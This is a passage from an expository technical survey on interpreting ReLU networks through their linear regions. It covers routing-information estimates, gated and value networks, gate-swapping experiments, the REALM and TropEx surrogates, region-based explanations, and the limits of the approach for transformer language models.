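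For MNIST images reduced to ten or more numbers, a tolerance of 0.5 brought the estimate for networks of width 15 to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below the label entropy of 3.32 bits. The reduction was at most 0.07 bits at width 25 and at most 0.004 bits at width 50, where almost every region had a distinct matrix and so very few could be merged. This may be partly because merging requires all last-layer gates to match. Few pairs of images agree on all 50 gates, and a single disagreement prevents a merger even if that gate has little effect.

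The result also depends on the tolerance. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 changed some estimates by up to 0.30 bits. The groups depend on the order in which the program visits the regions, because one region can resemble two others that do not resemble each other. At a tolerance of 0.3, different orders changed the estimate by up to 0.15 bits. A merged estimate below the label entropy is not necessarily accurate, since any sufficiently coarse grouping would also give a value below it.

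### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Even an accurate estimate does not show that the network has learned anything about the label. To test this, Mylius-Kroken and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on randomly shuffled labels, then measured the routing information about the true labels. The label entropy is 2.639 bits for the points in the plane and 0.949 bits for the tumours. The merged estimates use a tolerance of 0.3.

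| Data and width | Training labels | Test accuracy | Occupancy | Routing information (bits) | After merging (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, 5 | correct | 97.9% | 0.030 | 1.949 | 1.829 |
| Points, 5 | shuffled | 19.6% | 0.022 | 1.411 | 1.096 |
| Points, 25 | correct | 99.5% | 0.304 | 2.535 | 2.362 |
| Points, 25 | shuffled | 15.9% | 0.245 | 2.433 | 2.329 |
| Tumours, 5 | correct | 97.4% | 0.184 | 0.767 | 0.700 |
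| Tumours, 5 | shuffled | 62.5% | 0.211 | 0.469 | 0.295 |
| Tumours, 25 | correct | 97.2% | 0.900 | 0.949 | 0.885 |
| Tumours, 25 | shuffled | 63.3% | 0.933 | 0.946 | 0.932 |

For the points in the plane, the width-25 network with shuffled labels predicted the true class 15.9 percent of the time, which is worse than always guessing one of the larger classes. Its regions still carried 2.433 of the possible 2.639 bits of information about the true class. The remaining uncertainty is 0.206 bits, so guessing the most common true class in each region would label at least 89 percent of these test points correctly.

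The main explanation is that each class occupies its own part of the plane, so a small region usually lies entirely within one class, whether or not the network has learned the classes. Single-point regions matter less, as the occupancy was only 0.245. For the network of the same width with correct labels, using all 10,000 points instead of 2,000 cut the occupancy from 0.304 to 0.104 but lowered the estimate by only 0.02 bits.

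Comparing the estimates for correct and shuffled labels is therefore more informative than either estimate alone. For the points in the plane, the estimate was 0.54 bits higher with correct labels than with shuffled labels at width 5, but only 0.10 bits higher at width 25. Merging increased the first difference to 0.73 bits and reduced the second to 0.03 bits. For the wide tumour networks, merging reversed the order, giving the network with shuffled labels the higher estimate. Merging thus removes some information unrelated to learning, but only in narrow networks.

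Shuffling the labels is a strong control for the spatial effect but not for memorisation. The networks trained on points in the plane got only 21 to 23 percent of their shuffled training labels right, so they had barely learned them. A network that fitted every shuffled label might divide the input space quite differently.

One of the 75 calibration networks happened to carry label information that it did not use. This tumour network failed to train and did about as well as always guessing the more common diagnosis. At its last hidden layer, 89 of the 114 test inputs had identical activations. The routing estimate was still 0.39 of 0.95 bits, although part of that is probably bias from the small sample.

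A claim that regions contain class information therefore needs at least low occupancy and a comparison with shuffled labels. Without these, a high value may mean only that the regions are small and the classes occupy separate parts of the input space. A high value would be stronger evidence if the classes were thoroughly mixed in the input space, but networks that can separate such classes are usually large enough for almost every input to have its own region.

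The estimates also measure information about the true label, not the network's output. If the network's own predictions were used as labels, the routing loss would be zero, because the activations at any layer determine the prediction. The entropy of the predictions would then equal the sum of the routing information and the within-region information. This would show how well the gates predict the output, but not whether they cause it.

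## Separating the gates from the weights

In an ordinary ReLU unit, one set of weights determines both the gate and the value it lets through, so training cannot adjust the two independently. Several groups have therefore used a gating network to supply only the gates, and a separate value network of the same shape to supply the weights that those gates switch on and off. Researchers can then fix, replace or train the gates independently of the weights.

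### The output as a sum over paths

The separation relies on another way of writing a network's output. A path starts at one input, runs through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Each path contributes

input value × product of the gates on the path × product of the weights on the path,

and the output of a network without biases is the sum of these contributions. A bias acts like an extra input with the value 1, whose paths start at the unit it belongs to. In the three-unit network at (1, 0.8), where every gate is open, the paths through h₁ contribute 1, 0.8 and −1 (the last from the bias). The paths through h₂ contribute −2 and 1.6, and the final bias adds 0.5. The total is 0.9, as before.

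The first two factors depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every input. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* collects the first two factors of every path in one vector and the weight products in another, so the output is the inner product of the two. Each vector has one entry per path, and a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units has about 2 × 10¹¹ paths to each output but only about 150,000 weights. The weight products therefore cannot vary independently, and it would be a mistake to think of each path as a separate mechanism.

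The path view also gives a measure of how similar two inputs x and x′ are to the value network:

(x · x′) × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_L,

where n₁ is the number of first-layer units that are on for both inputs, n₂ the same number for the second layer, and so on. The product of these numbers counts the paths from any one input that are open for both x and x′. Because the overlaps multiply, depth magnifies differences between patterns. If 80 percent of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other in each of four layers, the inputs share 41 percent of their open paths. If the figure is 50 percent, they share only 6 percent.

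Lakshminarayanan and Singh, who introduced this measure, studied a value network with fixed gates and random initial weights that are independent of the gates. They proved that when the network is very wide, the gates affect what it learns only through their overlaps. In that limit, gradient descent is equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training input.

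### What random gates can do

Fiat and colleagues analysed the simplest case, a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Each unit has two weight vectors, u for the gate and w for the value, and outputs w · x if u · x is at least zero, and zero otherwise. Since gradient descent cannot train u, they drew it at random and kept it fixed. Fitting a network with k units is then a linear regression on k copies of the input, some of which the gates have set to zero.

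For m randomly drawn inputs of dimension d, roughly m/d units are provably enough to fit any set of labels, up to a logarithmic factor. This is close to the minimum, because it is about one trainable weight per example. A network can therefore memorise its training set without learning its gates.

A network with random gates can also predict correctly on new data. Fiat and colleagues considered inputs in small, well-separated clusters, with a different linear rule for the labels in each cluster. With enough units, random boundaries are unlikely to cut through any cluster, and the clusters' activation patterns differ enough for the network to apply a separate linear map to each. The number of units needed depends on the number of clusters, not on the number of examples. In this case the regions are useful to the network even though they don't depend on the labels.

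Fiat and colleagues also proved that random gates do nearly as well as a ReLU network whose weights stay close to their starting values. Learned gates can therefore make a large difference only if training moves the weights far from those values. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* reports that in Fiat and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, ReLU networks did marginally better than random gates. Fiat and colleagues meant to close this gap with a procedure that searched for better gates at random, without gradients.

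### Learned gates in a new network

Deeper networks show a clearer difference. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, the value network always starts from random weights and learns from the labelled training images. Its gates come from one of three sources:

- a gating network with random weights that never change;
- an ordinary ReLU network that has already learned the task and is now frozen;
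- a gating network that learns together with the value network.

The last option needs soft gates, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the pre-activation increases, because hard gates give gradient descent no signal. The other two use hard gates.

The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. SGD and Adam are two versions of gradient descent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the frozen learned gates' gain over random gates as a share of the ordinary network's gain over random gates.

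| Network and data | Random gates | Learned gates, frozen | Gates learned alongside | Ordinary ReLU network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.86 | 97.85 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.22 | 98.14 | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 63.21 | 67.02 | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 69.45 | 72.43 | 86% |
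| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 74.57 | 78.90 | 97% |
| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 77.12 | 80.32 | 95% |

The pooling networks average each feature over the whole image before classification. With pooling, a value network with learned gates almost matches the ordinary network. Without pooling, the match is weaker, and with SGD the learned gates close only half the gap. The shortfall could mean that the gates lack information, or that fixed gates make the weights harder to train.

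Starting the value network with the same random weights as the random gating network, rather than independent ones, made almost no difference (67.08 versus 67.09 percent in the last case). An ordinary ReLU network's advantage over random gates therefore does not come from an initial match between gates and weights.

Gates from later in training work better. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a pooling network for 60 passes through the data, saved a copy after every ten, and trained a new value network with the gates from each copy. Accuracy rose with each later set of gates, from 72 percent with the first to about 79 percent with the last.

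They use this rise to explain why real networks outperform the kernel method that corresponds to an infinitely wide network, in which the gates barely change. The learned gates surpass that method's 77.43 percent on CIFAR-10, but the comparison mixes architectures. The kernel was derived from a convolutional network that scored 83.30 percent, not from the one that scored 80.32 percent.

In an earlier experiment, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (*Deep Gated Networks*, 2020) trained only the gates, which were soft, and reached 56 percent accuracy. Training the gates alone can therefore produce useful learning, although in these experiments it worked less well than training only the weights behind random gates.

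### Withholding the image from the value network

In the experiments with fixed gates, the value network also received the image, so its accuracy depended on both the image and the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, replaced the value network's input with the constant 1, so it could distinguish images only through the gates. They trained both networks together from random weights. In a convolutional network with an accuracy of about 80 percent on CIFAR-10, the change made no significant difference.

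They also changed the order of the gates. Four convolutional layers allow 24 ways to assign the gating network's layers to the value network's layers, and each assignment stayed fixed during training and testing. Networks with the 23 changed orders performed about as well as the one with the original order, even though the gates of an early layer could now control a late one.

The similarity formula explains both results, at least for very wide networks. A constant input removes the factor x · x′ but leaves the overlaps, and reordering the layers doesn't change the product of the overlaps. The results are hard to reconcile with the usual view that the value network builds complex features from simple ones, layer by layer, so any such building must happen in the gating network.

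Another variant used an entirely linear gating network, so each gate's boundary was a single hyperplane in the input space. With the large architectures VGG-16 and ResNet-110, this variant reached at least 83.78 percent of the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The version with a ReLU gating network stayed within about 3 percent of the ordinary network's accuracy. Much of the performance therefore requires only flat boundaries, provided the value network can combine the gates along its paths.

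One comparison suggests that combining gates from different layers is important. Lakshminarayanan and Singh computed the gates for all 16 layers of VGG-16 directly from the image, each with a single linear step. The resulting network was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average vote of 16 networks that each had one convolutional layer. Both systems used gates that a shallow computation could produce, but only the first multiplied gates from different layers. The systems also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

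All the constant-input runs used soft gates, with the value 1/(1 + e^(−10z)) for a pre-activation z. A pre-activation of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.62, and one of 0.2 gives 0.88. The value network could therefore use an input's rough distance from a boundary as well as which side it was on. If pre-activations followed a standard normal distribution, about a quarter would lie within 0.3 of zero, where the gate is between about 0.05 and 0.95. Rounding every gate to 0 or 1 after training and measuring the accuracy again would test whether these graded values matter. With hard gates and a constant input, the output would be the same throughout each region, so any remaining accuracy would come from the activation pattern alone.

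### Is almost all the learned information in the gates?

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* concludes that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. The best evidence comes from the two pooling networks, where learned gates recover 95 and 97 percent of the gain over random gates. In the other four cases they recover 51 to 86 percent, which supports only a weaker claim.

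The learned gates alone are not enough to classify an image. The value network starts with random weights, so it would perform at about chance with any gates until it was trained on all the training labels again. The experiment shows that the old network's gates make good weights easy to find again, so the old network's specific weights are replaceable. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the weights store little information.

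The gates also reflect what the old weights have learned, because computing them for a new image requires all of the gating network's trained weights, including their magnitudes. A gate in the fourth layer gives yes-or-no information about a feature that three layers of ordinary computation have helped to extract. A new final layer trained on the old network's last activations would very probably also recover the old accuracy, and by the same reasoning almost all the information would be in the activations.

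A fairer test would give one value network the gates and another the magnitudes with uninformative gates. Supplying learned gates for only some layers would also help, because a value network might do well using only the gates of the last hidden layer. In the decoding experiments, the class could often be identified from that layer's pattern alone.

Finally, retraining shows what a new network can do with the gates, not how the old network works. In the old network, the same weights produce both the gates and the values, and the output might depend mainly on the magnitudes. A new value network could use the same gates quite differently.

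### Swapping gates in a trained network

A more direct test leaves the weights of a trained network unchanged. The researcher runs input x and records its gates, then runs a second input, x′, while forcing every unit to use the gate recorded for x. Since the gates determine the affine map, the result is

f(x′ with the gates of x) = Mₓx′ + cₓ = f(x) + Mₓ(x′ − x),

where Mₓ and cₓ are the matrix and constant vector of the region containing x. Mₓ is also the derivative of the output at x, which standard software computes automatically. The swap therefore needs no special equipment.

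Suppose the network assigns x and x′ to different classes. Let m be the score for x's class minus the score for the class of x′. The influence of the gates is then

s = [m(swapped) − m(x′)] / [m(x) − m(x′)].

The output follows the input that supplied the values if s is 0, and the input that supplied the gates if s is 1. A purely linear network always gives 0, because it applies the same map to every input. A value network with a constant input and hard gates always gives 1, because only the gates differ between the two inputs. An ordinary ReLU network could give a value between 0 and 1 or outside that range.

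Besides testing an untrained network, a useful control is to swap in gates from a different image of the same class as x′. If even these gates ruin the prediction, the swap is probably just pushing the network into unfamiliar states. Swapping one layer's gates at a time, and letting later layers compute their own, would reduce this problem and show which layers' gates affect the prediction.

Flipping a single gate gives limited information. Closing an open gate is the same as the usual experiment of setting that unit to zero, and opening a closed gate passes on a negative number, which a ReLU never outputs. A single flip also has little effect near the unit's boundary, so learning about the pattern as a whole would require flipping many gates at once.

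No published study appears to have run the swap, or systematically flipped single gates, in an unmodified trained ReLU network. Some studies freeze a language model's gates to make it linear for one prompt, but they keep the gates with the input that produced them, so they do not answer this question.

#### Flipped signs and random magnitudes

In the closest experiment, Göring and colleagues intervened on the signs and magnitudes of activations without retraining. They used feedforward networks on SVHN and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with four activation functions. When they reversed the signs of a random 20 percent of activations in every hidden layer, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, roughly chance, in all eight cases.

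In the other experiment, Göring and colleagues kept the original signs and replaced every magnitude with a random number. ResNet-18 still classified 93 to 95 percent of images correctly. The feedforward network lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU, 34 with GELU and 32 with SiLU (another smooth activation function), but only 2 with tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically. They conclude that signs carry more of the information than magnitudes do.

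Reversing the sign of an open ReLU unit with activation h makes it output −h, whereas closing its gate would make it output 0. A closed unit still outputs 0 when its sign is reversed. Reversing a typical 20 percent of the open units moves a layer's activation vector by about 89 percent of its length, compared with 45 percent if the same gates closed. The disturbance accumulates over the layers, so some of the collapse may reflect the size of the disturbance rather than the loss of information in the gates.

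The two interventions also differ in how far errors can spread. Reversed signs could change everything in the later layers, but after replacing the magnitudes, the program restored the correct signs at each layer. Göring and colleagues did this because wrong magnitudes in one layer would otherwise produce wrong signs in the next, which is also evidence that the network needs the magnitudes to set its later gates.

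When the experiment replaces every magnitude in the feedforward network, the last hidden layer outputs its original signs, taken from an undisturbed run, multiplied by random numbers. The earlier layers affect the output only through those signs, so the experiment tests whether the output weights can classify inputs from the last layer's signs. In the ReLU feedforward network, accuracy is much lower than with the original magnitudes but still far above chance.

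### Which gates training selects

If gates contribute to the computation, training should favour some gating patterns over others. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Make Haste Slowly* by matching ReLU networks with gated linear networks, in which fixed gates switch whole linear pathways on and off. A match always exists, since copying every gate from the ReLU network gives one. The match is useful only if it needs just a few pathways, because the mathematics of linear networks can then be used to predict how training proceeds.

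The first example has four data points whose first two coordinates form an exclusive-or problem. The third coordinate is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. A network can solve this task with two pathways, one for each class, or with four, one for each data point. In simulations, ReLU networks with 128 hidden units learned whichever solution the theory predicted would be faster to learn. The switch between the two solutions comes at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82. For smaller positive Δ, the networks learn the four-pathway solution, even though a linear boundary would separate the classes.

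The gates thus indicate the class above this threshold and the individual data point below it. A decoder can recover the class perfectly from the gates in both cases, so decoding alone would not reveal which solution the network had found.

In a second task, the network receives an object and one of three contexts, and must output properties of the object. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found that a ReLU network with one hidden layer behaves like four pathways. One is always active, and each of the other three is active in two of the three contexts, so no unit is specific to a single context. They proved that this gating scheme learns fastest among those that such a network can implement. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent pathway is active in all but one of them.

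This is a clear theoretical case of a network using information from its gates. The two active context-dependent pathways together identify the context, though neither does so alone, and without the gating the network could not select the right properties. However, the gates are the same for every object in a given context, so the values must carry the information about the object. This counts against the idea that gates hold nearly all the information.

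The theory assumes small initial weights and data with a convenient structure. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the first layer's units all stayed on and the second layer did the gating, again with pathways shared between contexts. The gated linear network then matched the ReLU network only approximately, and both varied from run to run. They also point out that a gated linear network with many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the ReLU network it replaces.

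#### Boundaries that move to where labels change

Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, studied where the learned boundaries go. They used a linear gating network, which makes every boundary a hyperplane, and a value network with a constant input. They generated the labels with a decision tree of 15 yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a hyperplane the input is on, so they could compare the learned boundaries with the correct ones.

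One experiment used a network with 100 input dimensions and 80 gates. Banerjee and colleagues measured the distance between two hyperplanes as the distance between their perpendicular vectors of length one. For random hyperplanes, this is typically about 1.41. Before training, no gate was closer than 1.17 to any of the 15 correct hyperplanes. After training, each correct hyperplane had a gate within about 0.1, an angle of roughly 6 degrees. Thirteen gates were within 0.3 of the hyperplane for the tree's first question.

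The tree is balanced, so both sides of the first question's hyperplane have the same mix of labels. A gate there would, by itself, have zero mutual information with the label, yet the network needs that boundary in combination with others. Measuring each gate separately could therefore miss the gates that matter most.

Banerjee and colleagues then built a new decision tree from the learned boundaries. They used the centre of the largest cluster of gate hyperplanes as the first split, divided the data along it, and trained new gated networks on each part to find the next splits. On data of this kind, the tree was 88.2 percent accurate, compared with 94.3 percent for the gated network and 82.3 percent for an ordinary ReLU network. In 500 dimensions, none of the three exceeded 66 percent.

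The alignment may be weaker on other tasks, because labels that come from hyperplanes suit a network whose gates are hyperplanes. The gated network was more accurate than a ReLU network on 18 of 20 real tabular datasets, but nobody knows the correct boundaries for such data. The gated networks also learned with soft gates, so their accuracy may depend partly on graded values, as with the earlier constant-input networks.

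## Replacing a network with a few merged regions

Banerjee and colleagues built a decision tree from learned boundaries as a simple stand-in for a network. To test the partition more generally, a researcher can sort a network's regions into a few groups, fit one simple model to each group, and measure how well the result reproduces the network on new inputs. If a few groups are enough, the useful part of the partition is coarse. If they are not, either the fine detail matters or the grouping was poor.

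Some regions can be merged without error. In the three-unit network, the output is zero in both (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), so one model covers both regions exactly. Merging regions with different affine maps usually introduces an error.

The right measure of success is agreement with the network rather than accuracy, because two classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on up to 20 percent of inputs if they err on different ones.

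The test also needs a baseline grouping that ignores the network, because linear models fit a smooth function well on almost any small, compact groups of inputs, as in the straight-line approximation of the sine. The network's partition contributes something only if groups based on its activation patterns do better than the same number of groups based on the raw inputs or on random gates.

### REALM

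*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) replaces networks for six prediction tasks with between 10 and 150 linear models each. It trains a student network with a single hidden layer of 256 or 512 units to imitate the original network, called the teacher. It does not group the teacher's own regions, because almost every input may have a region to itself. The student's training objective gives 70 percent of the weight to matching the teacher's outputs and 30 percent to matching the true labels. For images, the student first computes features with a convolutional layer, and all later steps use these features instead of the pixels.

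The second step groups the student's activation patterns. Each group k has a centre, a list of numbers μₖⱼ with one entry for each of the n hidden units. The distance from an input with gates gⱼ to the centre is

Dₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ [1 + (ω − 1)gⱼ] (gⱼ − μₖⱼ)².

If the centre consists of zeros and ones and ω is 1, this is the Hamming distance divided by n. Cheng and colleagues set ω to 2 or 10, so a mismatch counts for more when the input's gate is open. Each input belongs to every group to some degree, with a weight proportional to exp(−βDₖ). Cheng and colleagues raise β during training until most inputs belong almost entirely to one group. At β = 150, a group whose centre is 0.02 closer to the input than another group's gets about 20 times as much weight.

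The third step fits a linear model for each group and predicts with the weighted average of these models. The weights depend only on the gates, so the prediction can jump where a gate switches, unlike the output of a ReLU network, which is continuous.

This procedure differs from a pure replacement test in two ways. First, the groups come from the student's partition, which has only flat boundaries, not the teacher's. Second, the linear models are new and are trained on the true labels, except for some artificial examples that the teacher labels to fill out small groups, so they need not resemble the affine maps of either network.

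#### How much performance survives

Three of the datasets are tables: hourly bicycle rentals, Californian house values and types of forest cover. For the first two, the scores below are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. For forest cover, the score is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The linear model is a single model for the whole dataset. The last column, calculated from the others, is REALM's gain over the linear model as a share of the teacher's gain.

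| Data | Inputs | Groups | Linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 19 | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 54% |
| House values | 8 | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 70% |
| Forest cover | 54 | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 45% |

The student nearly matches the teacher, so most of the drop in performance comes from merging the regions and refitting. For house values and forest cover, performance improved as the number of groups rose from 5 to 200, though the last 50 added little for house values. For bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with 10 groups, at 134.7, and rose after that, probably because each linear model had less data to learn from. A few groups therefore do not reproduce these networks' performance, but the results do not show how much of the drop is due to missing detail and how much to the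 choice of groups.

The grouping could well be the cause. It groups regions with similar activation patterns, whereas Mylius-Kroken and colleagues compared the regions' matrices when they merged regions to estimate information. REALM's distance ignores downstream weights, so regions that are close by this measure may have dissimilar affine maps.

The other three datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of five kinds of flower. REALM nearly matched the teacher on MNIST with ten groups, but its score was nearly perfect with any number of groups from 5 to 200. On CIFAR-10, its score fell steadily as the number of groups rose. Neither result is evidence that dividing the inputs into groups helps. A single linear model on the student's features might do as well, but Cheng and colleagues did not test one.

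The image groups tend to reflect appearance more than class. One MNIST group contains strongly slanted 1s and another contains thin upright 1s, while the CIFAR-10 groups separate dogs by pose and trucks by the direction they face. When Cheng and colleagues replaced each linear model with its group's average value or class frequencies, performance fell on all six datasets, so the values of the inputs within each group matter as well as the group itself.

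#### The missing comparisons

Cheng and colleagues do not report how often REALM agrees with the teacher. All their scores compare predictions with the true answers, which other models can also predict well. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and does not use the network, had an error of 94.5 on bicycle rentals. That is much closer to the teacher's error than REALM's is, but a similar error does not make the random forest a description of the teacher.

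They also do not compare REALM with groupings that ignore the network's activation patterns, such as clusters of the raw inputs or of an untrained student's gates. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell from REALM's results whether the network's partition contributes anything. These other groupings might do well, because even random gates give similar inputs similar patterns. In Fiat and colleagues' analysis, random gates were enough to fit a separate linear map to each cluster of inputs.

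The two rival methods that Cheng and colleagues tested, MLM and SEE-Net, cluster the values of a network's hidden units instead of its gates. REALM beat the final, interpretable versions of both on all three tables. But these rivals did worse than a single linear model on bicycle rentals and forest cover, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether gates are better than values for grouping.

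Another result suggests that the exact groups matter little. To describe the grouping in a readable form, Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict each input's group directly from the input. It predicted the groups poorly on house values, with an AUC of 0.738. Yet when they used it to assign inputs to groups and refitted the linear models, the error fell slightly. This does not replace the missing comparison, because the logistic regression was trained on groups that came from the gates.

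This last version is easy to read one prediction at a time, but it is not a small model. For house values, its linear models have up to 1,350 coefficients and constants, and its logistic regression has up to 1,350 more. The student has 2,561 weights and biases and predicts more accurately.

In an artificial example, the gates did find the right groups. Cheng and colleagues generated 2,000 points from a surface with five flat parts and allowed each method five groups. REALM's groups followed the true edges most closely, MLM missed most of two parts, and SEE-Net cut across the edges. The comparison is visual, and real data may not consist of a few flat parts.

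### TropEx keeps the network's own affine maps

An earlier version of the replacement test, from 2021, keeps the network's affine maps and changes where they apply. Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, in *TropEx*, start from the fact that a ReLU network's output can take the form

f(x) = maxᵢ(aᵢ · x + bᵢ) − maxⱼ(cⱼ · x + dⱼ).

Each maximum picks the largest of a list of affine functions. For a realistic network, these lists are extremely long. The algorithm keeps only the terms that are largest at the training examples, which leaves one linear region per example. The shortened function gives the same outputs as the network on the training data. For a new input, the largest remaining terms determine the output, even if the full network would have used terms that were removed.

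According to the summary in *Network Parameterisation and Activation Functions in Deep Learning* (Trimmel, 2023), accuracy on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images fell a lot for convolutional networks but was much more stable for fully connected ones. The difference appeared even between a convolutional and a fully connected network with the same number of units after each layer of weights.

Almost every training and test image had its own region, so the shortened function nearly always had to apply another region's affine map to a test image. This worked fairly well for the fully connected networks, which suggests that much of the detail between training examples is unnecessary. The convolutional networks lost more accuracy, perhaps because their affine maps were more varied. Another possible reason is that the shortened function applied adequate maps to the wrong inputs.

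Even the successful cases only weakly support a coarse partition. With one region per training example, these datasets give tens of thousands of regions, and the shortened function needs more storage than the network. The test accuracies, like REALM's results, do not measure agreement with the network.

### Explaining single decisions

Regions can also help explain individual decisions without being merged. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute the affine map for a given input and read off how much each input feature contributes to the output. They report that this reproduces every prediction without error. It must do so, even for a network with random weights, because the map is the network's own calculation for that input.

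Barua and colleagues also propose using the map to calculate what would happen if a feature changed. The calculation is exact only until a gate switches, as one does between (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.8) in the three-unit network.

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the inequalities that define a region as well as its affine map. To explain why a network chose an action, they:

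1. record the gates for the input and write down the inequality that each gate imposes;
2. add inequalities requiring the chosen action to have the highest score;
3. remove every inequality that follows from the others, using one linear program for each.

The remaining inequalities are the explanation. Suppose the three-unit network brakes whenever its output exceeds 0.6. At (1, 0.8), where all the gates are open, the region is defined by the inequalities x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and 3x₂ > x₁ + 0.5. The braking condition adds 3x₂ > x₁ + 1.1. This makes the first and third inequalities redundant, so the explanation is "x₁ > x₂ and 3x₂ > x₁ + 1.1".

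This correctly describes where the network brakes within that region, but it includes the condition x₁ > x₂ only because a gate switches at x₁ = x₂. The network also brakes at (0.6, 0.8), on the other side of that boundary. So even the shortest possible explanation for a region can include conditions that don't affect the decision.

The method can also explain why the network did not choose another action. If the network chooses that action somewhere in the same region, the explanation is the inequality between the two scores. Otherwise, the algorithm tries patterns that differ in one gate, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the network chooses the other action. It then reports the inequalities that differ.

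In the region containing (0.2, 0.3), for example, the output is always 0.5, so the network never brakes there. Opening the gate of h₁ leads to a region where the network sometimes brakes, so the explanation for not braking is that x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. But at x₁ + x₂ = 1.05 in the new region, the output is 0.55 and the network still does not brake, because the gate opens at 1 but the decision doesn't change until 1.1. The search also ranks regions by the number of gates that differ, so the first one it finds may not require the smallest change to the input.

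Woods and colleagues designed the method for control policies, networks that choose actions for autonomous systems, but they report no tests on control tasks and give no network sizes. They describe their discussion as purely theoretical and say real users and regulators still need to assess the explanations.

### Why most tests use small or tabular problems

One obstacle is the amount of computation the search requires. In a network with 100 hidden units, 100 patterns differ from a given pattern in one gate, 4,950 differ in two and 161,700 differ in three. Woods and colleagues' search may need to solve a linear program for each. Barua and colleagues' method needs no search, but their networks for tabular data still have only 8 to 28 hidden units.

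Each group also needs enough data to fit its own model. The house-value training set has 13,209 examples, or about 88 for each of the 150 groups, and each linear model has nine parameters. With 20 groups, CIFAR-10 has 2,250 training images per group. A linear model from its 3,072 pixel values to ten classes would have more than 30,000 parameters. REALM instead uses 384 learned features, which reduces this to 3,850.

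Explanations in terms of pixels are also hard to read. A coefficient for one pixel means little by itself, whereas a coefficient for the age of a house is easy to understand, and learning that REALM's is positive in one group and negative in another is informative. There are fewer learned features than pixels, but the features themselves need explaining.

Larger networks also make the inequalities harder to read, because each hidden unit adds an inequality that can involve every input. Woods and colleagues suggest listing the corners of a region instead, which gives the range of each input. This is feasible with few inputs, as in many control problems. But a box in D dimensions has 2ᴰ corners, which is 256 for eight inputs and far too many to list for an image.

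## Regions in language models

Explanations based on regions assume that a network computes an exact affine map in each region. Current language models do not compute such maps. They are transformers, which alternate attention with feedforward layers, and many of the feedforward layers use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which outputs z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gate σ(z) rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the slope changes everywhere and never jumps.

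Llama 3 and many other recent models use SwiGLU, in which each unit multiplies two numbers computed from the same input x:

SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(w·x) × (v·x).

Replacing SiLU with ReLU would bring back hard gates but not affine maps. With the gate open, the output would be (w·x)(v·x), which is quadratic in x. Attention and normalisation are not affine either, because attention averages information from several tokens using weights that depend on those tokens, and normalisation divides the activations by a measure of their overall size.

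A researcher can still record which pre-activations are positive, as Black and colleagues did to cluster the sign patterns in GPT-2 small. These signs divide the input space of each feedforward layer into polytopes. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) point out that the units in models like Llama 2 have no biases, so every boundary passes through the origin and the regions are cones. They also call the piecewise affine formula exact for these layers, because a smooth unit can be seen as choosing its region probabilistically. But the probabilities vary within a region, so the region no longer has a single affine map.

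### Belonging to several regions at once

The probabilistic view comes from Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*. A ReLU unit chooses between two affine functions, 0 and z, and outputs the larger. The choice ignores how close the two are, and so how near the input is to the boundary. Balestriero and Baraniuk replace it with a probability. They model the layer's input as coming from one of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each state of the unit, and derive

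probability that the unit is on = e^z / (e^0 + e^z) = σ(z).

The average output is then σ(z) × z + (1 − σ(z)) × 0, which is SiLU. A unit is on with probability 0.52 when its pre-activation is 0.1, and with probability 0.99 when it is 5.

A parameter β between 0 and 1 controls how sharp the choice is. The gate becomes σ(ηz), with η = β/(1 − β). At β = 0, every gate is one half and the unit is linear. At β = 0.5 the unit is SiLU, and as β approaches 1 it approaches a ReLU. The soft gates in Lakshminarayanan and Singh's constant-input networks correspond to β of about 0.91. GELU is close to the unit with β = 0.63.

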